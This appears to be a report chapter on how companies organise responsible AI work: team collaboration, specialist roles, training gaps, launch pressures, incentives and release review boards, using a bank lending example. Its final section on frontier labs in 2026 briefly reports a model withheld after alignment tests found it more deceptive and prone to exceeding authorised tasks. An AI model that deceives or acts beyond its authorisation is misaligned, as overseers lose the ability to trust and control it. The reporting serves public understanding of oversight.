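Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people in 28 organisations, mostly outside the largest technology companies. Twenty-three worked mainly on machine learning and only nine on software engineering, so the study reflects data scientists' views more than software engineers'. The interviewees described problems with requirements, data and integration.

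Thirteen organisations built a model first and designed a product around it. Another thirteen started with the product and added a model, and two worked on both at once. When product staff went first, they could promise things no model could deliver, such as the project manager who wanted to claim that a product had no false positives. Data scientists who went first tended to neglect everything except the model. One team's customers were fairly happy with the results but disliked how the system looked and worked.

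Data scientists rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Only two people on model teams said they had received fairness requirements, and nine interviewees said fairness wasn't a concern yet. This suggests that data scientists sometimes ignored fairness because nobody had asked for it. The interviews took place no later than 2021, so practice may have changed.

Data caused the most frustration. One data scientist received a spreadsheet with 50 rows and was expected to build a model from it.

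When integrating their work, data scientists and software engineers sometimes used the same word for different things. Data scientists may say "performance" when they mean accuracy, while many software engineers mean response time. A manager at the bank who asked for better performance could get a more accurate model that kept applicants waiting. Engineers also complained about data scientists' untidy code, and data scientists complained about having to do engineering.

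Sometimes nobody tested the complete product. Several model teams considered their work finished once they had measured the model's accuracy, and several product teams hadn't planned to test the whole system either. Some companies left system testing to an existing quality assurance team that had never tested a machine-learning product.

### One model, two companies

One organisation in the study was building software to check quality in its own production process. A small team there was developing the product and would also use it. It hired four data scientists from another company to build the model, and two of them had some background in software engineering.

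The product team decided which data to use without consulting the data scientists, one of whom said, "I had no say on that." The product team's goals were vague at first and changed as it saw what early models could do. The data scientists then struggled to get enough data, partly because it was confidential, and to get anyone to explain it. They spent a lot of time persuading the product team that data quality mattered. The product team also treated providing data as a one-time task, although the model would need new data as conditions changed.

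The data scientists had to deliver the model as a working service, which included engineering work they would have preferred to leave to engineers. They also found it hard to decide when the model was good enough. Because the data scientists couldn't show clear test results, others trusted the model less and were reluctant to adopt it. After release, the model had no proper monitoring, and the product team was reluctant to pay for continuing maintenance.

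Both interviewees spoke from the data scientists' side, so the product team's account is missing. Contractors who write conventional software would recognize much of this, because their customers also change their minds. But these data scientists needed the customer's data even to find out whether the job was possible.

Nahar and colleagues recommend involving data scientists when settling requirements, and writing down what each team expects from the other. The organisations that developed the model and product in parallel reported fewer problems, but there were only two of them.

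### What skills do the specialist jobs require?

In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) analysed 79 job advertisements from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. They identified seven main occupations.

| Occupation | Advertisements | Main work | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researcher | 24 | Develop ways to make models fairer, safer and easier to explain | Programming, research and clear communication, usually with a PhD |
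| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | Assess a system's effects and connect research, legal and product teams | Research methods, knowledge of regulation, leading discussions and some data analysis |
| Data scientist | 10 | Test models for fairness and transparency | Data analysis, programming, auditing and some knowledge of social science |
| Engineer | 8 | Build tools that check for bias and safety problems | Software development, machine learning and safety design |
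| Manager | 7 | Introduce responsible practices to a product or company | Business sense, setting priorities and persuading colleagues |
| Policy analyst | 4 | Interpret laws and policies and apply them within the company | Legal knowledge and familiarity with AI |
| Director | 4 | Set strategy for the whole company | Leadership, building relationships and knowledge of technology and policy |

Rismani and Moon interviewed no data scientists or engineers, so the rows for those two roles come entirely from job advertisements, which describe the people employers hope to find. Employers who specified a subject for managers mainly wanted a technical degree, but most of the five managers interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy.

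People in these jobs usually specialised in one or two disciplines and had learned to work with others. This supports the experts who told Rani and colleagues that employers shouldn't require deep expertise in both technology and ethics. Many of these workers described themselves as translators, because a word such as "fairness" means different things to a statistician and a lawyer.

### Translating between roles

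Suppose the bank's data scientist reports that the loan model satisfies equalised odds, while a user researcher finds that people with irregular incomes give up halfway through the application form. Both findings are about fairness, but the data scientist's figures leave out everyone who never finished the form, so someone has to consider the two findings together.

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One product manager went through a model's false positives and false negatives with technical and customer-facing staff at regular team meetings. A data scientist and user researchers wrote a glossary that explained fairness measures using healthcare scenarios. A machine-learning engineer, tired of answering the same questions,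 wrote a short course in their spare time, which the company later gave to all new employees.

Others attached fairness to something their company already took seriously. One data scientist's company kept rejecting a fairness checklist, so the data scientist's team added fairness questions to a privacy assessment that every product team already had to complete. People from other teams then began asking to work on fairness. But the data scientist doubted the arrangement would last and wanted more attention to conflicts between privacy and fairness, such as the bank's dilemma over recording ethnicity.

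Another tactic was to score each model from one to ten because, as one product manager put it, engineers "just don't like low scores". Participants who used numbers this way knew that the numbers left out much of what fairness means. A low score may get an engineer's attention, but the engineer can't tell from it why applicants abandon the form.

Colleagues often underestimated how much work this took. When a designer scheduled a second workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked whether the team had already found the answer at the first one. All the participants had worked on fairness with people in other roles, so the study shows what committed people do but not how common such collaboration is.

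User researchers and designers often do this translation, but they can struggle to influence a product early. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), based on interviews with 21 practitioners in 14 organisations, reports that AI projects rarely start with users' needs. Designers find it hard to define the user experience before they know what the model can do.

Language models have made it easier for designers to try out ideas before engineers build the product. For *Designing Responsible AI* (2023), Wang, Madaio and colleagues interviewed 15 user-experience staff and eight responsible AI experts at one large technology company in mid-2022. Seven of the user-experience staff regularly tried out ideas by writing prompts in an internal tool. With a tool like this, a designer at the bank could see how a draft assistant answers someone who has missed two payments.

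User-experience staff also arranged short talks on responsibility at the start of design projects, and some wrote their own guidelines. This work wasn't part of their formal training or job requirements, and they had less power than the official experts to change a project's direction. The researchers worked at the same company and looked for people already involved in responsible AI, so other designers there may do much less.

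### From volunteers to specialists

Responsible AI work used to depend more on volunteers. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of 26 interviewees said they did this work outside their official jobs, while the other 15 had official roles in it. According to the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues, early studies mostly described individual advocates. Studies since 2023 more often describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts whose jobs formally include responsible AI.

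The change is probably real, but it was more gradual than this suggests. More than half the interviewees in the 2020 study already had official roles, and employers were advertising such jobs that year. The engineer who wrote a course in their spare time and the designers who taught themselves appear in studies from 2023. Researchers who recruit by job title will also find more specialists once those titles exist.

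A job title doesn't guarantee training either. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review reported insufficient expertise or training, and many of those papers are recent. Only 54 of the 161 date from before 2023, so even if all 54 reported the problem, more than 66 of the 107 later papers must have too. Some of the later papers used older interviews, and the count doesn't measure how serious the gaps were. Still, it is strong evidence that appointing specialists hasn't solved the problem.

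The gaps affect several roles. In a 2023 study the review cites, practitioners lacked a basic understanding of privacy techniques such as federated learning. Many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn general goals into instructions engineers could follow. User researchers and policy officers found generative models harder to understand than older models that sort cases into categories.

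*Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job* (Madaio, Kapania and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had developed training or learning materials. Most participants had learned responsible AI work on the job, and many had taught themselves. They searched internal websites, read research papers and followed people on social media, but often weren't sure which sources to trust. One educator said newcomers might not find their company's materials because they didn't know the company used the term "responsible AI".

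Some participants applied ethics they had studied at university, in subjects such as design, philosophy of technology and medical ethics. Few had learned about ethics in computer science courses, because they had studied something else or their courses left it out. Madaio and colleagues cite an analysis that found only 12% of nearly 200 AI and machine-learning courses listed any ethics topic. Workplace training often focused on using toolkits or following company procedures, but participants wanted to learn more about how AI systems harm people in practice. This may help explain why some practitioners can run a fairness toolkit without understanding what it measures.

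People also learn from colleagues. For *The Conduit by which Change Happens*, Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio (2025) held workshops with 21 industry educators and found that this learning continues during the main phases of responsible AI work. It helps a new employee with experienced colleagues more than it helps the only person working on responsible AI at a startup.

### Should specialists do the work, or everyone?

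The people Rismani and Moon interviewed disagreed about the future of their profession. Some expected that everyone in a company would eventually be responsible for the social effects of AI. Many others thought companies would need dedicated specialists.

One argument for specialists is that work without a clear owner tends to fall to whoever cares most. A research scientist told Deng and colleagues for their 2023 study that engineers and data scientists walked out of meetings and left most of the work to others. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* also reports that responsible AI work was neglected because roles were unclear. The untested products in Nahar and colleagues' study suggest that the same happens to ordinary quality checks.

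Specialists also have to know about a project early enough to influence it. The experts and user-experience staff whom Wang and colleagues interviewed often "dropped in" on projects after they had begun, when earlier decisions were hard to reverse. Many of the experts worked mostly with teams that had asked for help, and a central group that works this way will probably have the least contact with the teams that most need its help.

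Compulsory reviews reach reluctant teams but may not change how they think. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied practitioners who were not advocates of responsible AI, including some at companies with mandatory harm assessments, who often found the process bureaucratic. Participants in the comparison group generally named only obvious harms and routine remedies, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" Some participants who received memorable stories about AI harms began to take more responsibility, although the groups were small.

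The 2026 review recommends both dedicated staff with clear responsibility and checks built into everyone's normal work. This makes sense because the two sides are mostly arguing about different tasks. Any developer at the bank could notice that a new form has no space for income from a second job, but a developer shouldn't have to choose alone between equal opportunity and demographic parity. Companies often divide security work similarly, with developers following basic rules and specialists handling harder problems.

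None of these studies compared products made under the two arrangements, so the case for combining the two depends on practitioners' accounts of what went wrong with each. Combining them is also an option only for companies that can afford specialists. Smaller firms often rely on free guidance or hire consultants as needed.

### Users, clinicians and annotators

Many people who could spot a problem aren't on the development team. About 30% of respondents to Rani and colleagues' survey never worked with non-technical experts on AI projects. Teams that do consult outsiders often do so late or indirectly.

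| People | What teams ask them to do | When | Why their warnings may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Try the product, look for failures and report problems | Usually after the main features are finished | Their views often pass through user researchers or customer support |
| Clinicians and other experts | Judge whether the system is accurate, safe and useful | When their schedules and the budget allow | They have little time and may not be able to see internal data |
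| Annotators | Label examples according to written instructions | Before training or evaluation | They often work for a contractor and have few ways to question the instructions |

According to the review by Deng and colleagues, companies have increasingly involved users in testing and red teaming since 2023. But a customer testing the bank's finished assistant can more easily complain about a confusing answer than question whether a chatbot should advise people in debt at all. Teams also have trouble recruiting people from marginalised groups, partly because of restrictions on collecting demographic data. Managers may be reluctant to show unfinished features to outsiders.

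Clinicians can raise concerns that a development team has no authority to resolve. In one study in the review, healthcare experts worried that pressure to launch quickly and make money conflicted with patient care. Developers can correct a wrong dose in an AI system's answer, but they usually can't change the company's launch date.

Annotators may see a problem before anyone else. Suppose the bank's payslip supplier tells annotators to record basic salary, and one of them notices that this leaves out night-shift pay, which is much of what nurses and security guards earn. The labelling screen has space only for a number, and the annotator works for a contractor with a tight deadline, so the problem goes unreported. The payslip reader then learns to understate these workers' incomes, and the loan model rejects some who would have repaid.

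The review reports that annotators often lack both training in recognising fairness problems and a way to report them. One participant told Nahar and colleagues that some of the people who collect data don't know enough about the product to understand what its developers need. Another had given several labelling companies the same unclear instructions and received widely different labels. Measuring how often annotators agree can reveal such confusion, but it wouldn't catch the payslip problem, because every annotator could follow the bad instruction correctly.

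Some companies have improved annotators' pay, offered mental health support and made it easier for them to talk to engineers. Researchers have also proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that review research on human subjects, which could hear from annotators, users and outside experts. The review found that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or resources.

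## What pressures hold the work back, and who can delay a release?

Suppose a week before the bank launches its new lending system, its responsible AI specialist learns that the payslip reader leaves out night-shift pay. The supplier needs three weeks to fix it. The product manager has already promised senior managers a launch date, and nobody at the bank has said whether the specialist can postpone a launch.

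Practitioners in many studies describe resistance to delays like this. Deng and colleagues found that more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed mention companies giving responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

### Deadlines

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) describe how launch dates affect this work. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies with thousands of employees. They had contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The study may therefore miss the companies that control their employees most tightly.

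Participants said product teams were mostly friendly and willing to help, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and often the money needed for work such as relabeling a faulty dataset. One participant recalled that nobody opposed her suggestions, but teams told her they had to get to launch.

Teams often came to the specialists after training a model, when any major change would cause a delay. One specialist thought earlier contact would have prevented most of the resulting anger, and wondered why teams came so late. They may have put off the review because they expected it to take time.

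Some managers never ask their company's responsible AI team for help, and some may not know that one exists. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director outside the field who had never consulted the company's fairness team and said a small team couldn't audit every product. The director added that fairness problems rarely arose because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticised its algorithms for racial bias. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Replies from six acquaintances can't show how common this is.

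Deadlines also limit how much a team tests. According to Deng and colleagues, participants in studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025) said unreasonable time limits had restricted them to superficial checks for bias.

*Pragmatic Fairness* (Smith, Burke and Fiesler, 2025) draws on interviews with 21 fairness experts from universities and industry. It describes how competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win colleagues' support lead to "satisficing", which means settling for a result that is good enough. At the bank, the specialist might compare approval rates for men and women because those figures are ready, and skip shift workers because nobody recorded who works nights. A limited check is better than none, but this one covers only the groups the bank could check before the launch date.

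### What employers reward

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on their responsible AI projects alone. Most said their employers acted only under outside pressure, especially from bad press, and many said the subject could be taboo at work.

Interviewees most commonly said their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Product teams tracked figures such as clicks, new users and lost customers, none of which measured whether anyone had prevented harm. Many volunteers struggled to fit responsible AI work into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use. Some of these volunteers had risked their careers.

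Ali and colleagues found much the same a few years later. Companies set "North Star" metrics, a few overall targets such as revenue or monthly users, and people's promotions depended on meeting them. At a company that made its money from user engagement, an intern was assigned to find evidence that the product caused harm. Anyone who wanted to slow users down had to show that the company would otherwise lose even more money. The intern never saw evidence that strong, and without it the company kept favouring features that increased engagement.

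One participant had been advised to get the chief executive to adopt a North Star metric for fairness. Such a metric would get managers' attention, but it could also encourage them to improve the number without improving the product. When another participant recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer or legal standard.

A practitioner quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* said, "We're rewarded for shipping the model."

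### Staffing and personal risk

Many studies in the review describe responsible AI teams as severely understaffed, with too few designers, user-facing staff and policy specialists. Companies tend to assign engineers and data scientists to build models, which leaves fewer people to test them. Practitioners often fill the gaps by taking on work outside their formal jobs, which many papers describe as a major cause of burnout. Some of their colleagues choose projects with more resources instead.

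Frequent reorganisations also make the work harder. The intern in Ali and colleagues' study had three managers in three months and couldn't find out what earlier employees had tried. Specialists without formal authority depend on knowing whom to persuade, so they may have to start again whenever a company rearranges its teams.

Objecting can also be risky. One participant had started a company's AI ethics work but left after realising that the job would mean acting as a whistle-blower without protection if a serious problem appeared near a launch. Another participant, a woman of color, often felt she had to speak up, and said the people most invested in the work tended to belong to marginalised groups.

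Several participants mentioned Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) says she was fired while trying to publish a paper about the risks of ever larger language models. It also says that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying it had moved individual workers into product teams. Such a move can bring specialists closer to the work, but they may find it harder to object to a launch if they report to the manager in charge of it.

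### Start-ups

Deng and colleagues conclude that supporting responsible AI is harder for start-ups than for large technology companies. Crockett and colleagues (2021), for example, found that people in small businesses saw the value of checking models for bias and explaining their outputs, but had little time for either because their companies were trying to survive.

Suppose the bank's payslip supplier is a start-up with enough money to operate for four months. A three-week delay would use up about a sixth of the time it has left. The bank could absorb the same delay easily, though its product manager might miss a target.

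One engineer who spoke to researchers about ethical concerns at work remembered an employer that had sold user data to advertisers when it was desperate for revenue. The engineer said almost everyone would choose doing "something uncomfortable" over closing the business.

One advantage of small companies is that a founder can postpone a launch without consulting a committee. But if the founder decides to go ahead, there may be nobody else to appeal to. Deng and colleagues consider it an open question how start-ups could assign responsibility for this work in a way that lasts.

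### Do other software teams face the same pressures?

The engineer who described the sale of user data took part in a study that wasn't limited to AI. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They received 115 survey replies between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

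This is some of the best evidence for a comparison with ordinary software, although most interviewees were building "smart" machines of some kind. The researchers looked for people with concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are.

Whether a company acted depended largely on how much of its business the concern called into question.

| Subject of the concern | Example | What happened |
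|---|---|---|
| A bug | A possible error in a safety simulation for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could wrongly deny people flood insurance | The client refused a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| A feature | An app that tracked employees' locations even when they were off-site | The manager shared the privacy concern but said the engineer's solution was too much work |
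| A whole product | A model for finding customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer left and thought the project had probably failed as a result |
| The company's business | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in objecting, because it would mean asking the founders to close the company |

The crane company had a strong interest in fixing the bug because of several recent high-profile accidents. The insurance client had no comparable reason to care about people it might wrongly refuse. None of these outcomes depended on whether the software had learned from data.

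Quality and accessibility work face similar pressures. One respondent said companies outside the technology industry care only about keeping the business running, so they neglect software maintenance. An interviewee who worked on virtual reality suggested letting people use the product with one hand, as a well-known competitor did, and was told that "nobody asked for it".

Security has a stronger position than AI ethics in many companies. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed either said their employers had no formal process for AI ethics or contrasted AI ethics with security and privacy, where checks are required. Many saw those fields as examples to follow. But Ali and colleagues cite earlier research showing that security and privacy also rely on committed individuals within software teams.

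Deadlines, cost-cutting and demanding clients are general problems in software. Responsible AI work may be easier to postpone partly because people disagree about what a system has to achieve. A wrong weight in a crane simulation is clearly an error, but a manager can ask why a three-point gap in approval rates is acceptable and a four-point gap isn't. Corrections can also take longer if a team has to collect new data and retrain a model.

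IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 software developers surveyed in 2024 had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo analysed the survey.

### When one engineer refuses

A single engineer can sometimes delay a release. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees believed that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients, and told a manager, "you are going to have to write me up or fire me". Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

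Few people can risk losing their job by objecting. Participants found it easier to object if they had savings, family who could support them, or no dependants. One had received life insurance money after a parent's death and no longer needed the salary. Another pointed out that Indian engineers on US work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and can't quickly find another.

Refusing to work on a project doesn't always stop it. One respondent turned down a contract for ethical reasons, and the company hired someone else. The respondent later thought it might have been better to accept the contract and do the work badly. In another case, a client cancelled a project after a contractor resigned.

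*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) also found that individual power varies. The 40 developers interviewed said they had some authority to intervene in their systems for ethical reasons, but they often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they were making. The developer who wrote the bank's payslip labelling instructions may have seen "record basic salary" as a technical detail.

### Arguments for more time and money

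Specialists who can't order a delay have to argue for one. Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners use or recommend: responsible AI work can take less effort, protect long-term profit and reputation, meet customers' demands, and help the company comply with the law.

Reducing the effort required is the least controversial response to these pressures. Some of the specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed made automated tools as easy to use as possible so that more product teams would adopt them. This works best for problems that a team already knows how to measure.

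Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees appealed to the fear of reputational damage by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that it is much cheaper to fix problems before a launch than afterwards.

Whether a delay saves the bank money depends on the chance that anyone will find out about the payslip error. Suppose a three-week delay would cost the bank $50,000 and public exposure would cost it $400,000. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected cost of launching on time is $80,000, so the bank saves money by waiting. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is only $40,000, so the bank saves money by launching, even though the error harms just as many nurses and security guards. Even when waiting is cheaper for the bank, the product manager may prefer to launch, because a delay would count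 against the manager's targets for the quarter.

Customer demand can be more immediate. In two studies in the review, work on explainability gained support once colleagues saw that customers wanted it. But the supplier of the payslip reader sells to the bank, and the reader's mistakes most hurt applicants who never become the bank's customers. Neither company's sales figures may reflect those applicants' interests.

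Some practitioners avoid talking about ethics. One of Ali and colleagues' participants rarely used the word "fairness" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A researcher in Widder and colleagues' study raised concerns about bias and surveillance in software that identifies people by their faces, but also argued that the team was too short of staff to build it. The staffing argument persuaded the team to switch to the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person, but it would fail in a team with plenty of staff.

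### Regulation as leverage

A legal penalty can make waiting cheaper for the bank again. If exposure also led to a $300,000 fine, a 10% chance of exposure would raise the expected cost of launching on time to $70,000.

Participants in Ali and colleagues' study agreed that regulation would make company leaders take the work more seriously, especially if it included fines. They also hoped that legal standards would settle some questions that employees were trying to answer alone. But some worried that uniform rules could do harm, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic information about its users.

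Deng and colleagues found that the prospect of regulation often led companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set aside money. This gives practitioners a useful argument, but it weakens if the deadline moves. The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and set most of the duties for such systems to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, to December 2027 at the latest. A specialist at the bank who had used the original date to ask for more staff would then have had to explain why the request was still urgent.

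### Do business arguments lead to real change?

Critics object that business arguments encourage companies to look responsible without changing much. Deng et al. cite Metcalf et al. (2019) and Mittal et al. (2024), who describe organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Practitioners in many other studies shared this worry.

Legal requirements can also lead companies to comply only for show. Deng and colleagues cite Lauren Edelman's research on how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Companies set up formal procedures that courts accepted as evidence of good conduct, even when the employers' practices hadn't changed. Ari Waldman later found a similar pattern in privacy. A bank could likewise create a responsible AI committee that keeps careful minutes but never delays a product launch.

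The objection is strongest when a harm is hard to detect, because the financial case for preventing it is then weakest. It is less convincing as a reason to avoid business arguments altogether. A night-shift nurse benefits from an accurate payslip reader whatever the bank's motive for fixing it, and the specialists in these studies often had no authority to rely on instead. Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they identified. The bank would then show that it had corrected the reader or explain why it launched without the fix.

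### Release reviews and review boards

A release review is a check that a system must pass before launch. A few participants in Ali and colleagues' study worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment classed a product as a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve it. These participants usually liked the process because it could catch problems that less experienced colleagues had missed. Most of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also wanted companies to require such reviews before releasing new features.

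Some organisations use an algorithm review board. According to RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, such a board oversees and approves an organisation's use of AI, and its members have expertise in data science and AI, cybersecurity, law and ethics. A bank might add a loan officer, who could recognise a mistake in an applicant's income.

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), RTI researchers Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 technical staff at companies, universities, government bodies and nonprofits. They confirmed that algorithm review boards exist in finance and found "extensive use" of them in health.

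This seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues, who cite the same study as evidence that review boards are relatively rare. Boards could be common in health and finance and rare elsewhere, perhaps because hospitals and banks already have committees that review research or risk. But a sample of 17 people spread over several sectors is too small to show how common boards are in any of them.

What a board can do about a launch depends on its powers.

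| Board's power | What it could do about the payslip reader | How the launch could still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Give advice | Recommend waiting three weeks | The product manager ignores the advice |
| Demand a written decision | Make the manager explain why the bank won't wait | The manager writes an explanation and signs it |
| Give or withhold approval | Refuse approval until the supplier fixes the reader | Senior managers overrule the board |
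| Issue a final veto | Stop the launch | The team classes the system as low-risk, so the board never reviews it |

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 groups discussed how a fictional AI company should change. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so they were probably more sympathetic to the idea than most managers would be.

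Such a veto would protect a specialist from a manager with a deadline, but it would also let one mistaken person block a useful product indefinitely. If the bank's old system refuses even more night-shift workers than the new one would, delaying the launch could harm the people the specialist wants to protect. Alternatively, the specialist could be allowed to pause a launch briefly while people outside the product team decide.

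The timing of a review also matters. At an early review, the bank could still choose another supplier, but it wouldn't yet have test results. Just before the launch, it would have those results, but it would also have spent most of its budget and announced a date. A bank that wanted its reviewers to have real influence would need both reviews.

### Frontier laboratories in 2026

Several events and public statements from 2026 illustrate these conflicts at the companies that build the most advanced models. They aren't a representative sample, so they can't show what is typical, even at the companies involved.

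On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signers shows that concern extends well beyond a few dissenters. But the signers were self-selected, so the letter doesn't show what share of their colleagues agree.

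In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

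This is a clear case of a company holding back an important product because of its own tests. It doesn't show who could make that decision or whether anyone argued against it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said talking to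 METR was part of the job.

These public accounts don't establish who is right. The researchers also said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees may be unsure which conversations with outsiders could get them fired.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These beliefs don't establish how dangerous the models were.

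Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. At the bank, postponing the launch would protect applicants from the payslip reader's error, because the tool can't affect their loans until the bank uses it. A powerful AI agent, however, could cause harm while its developers are still using it inside the company, so a review held only before public release could come too late.
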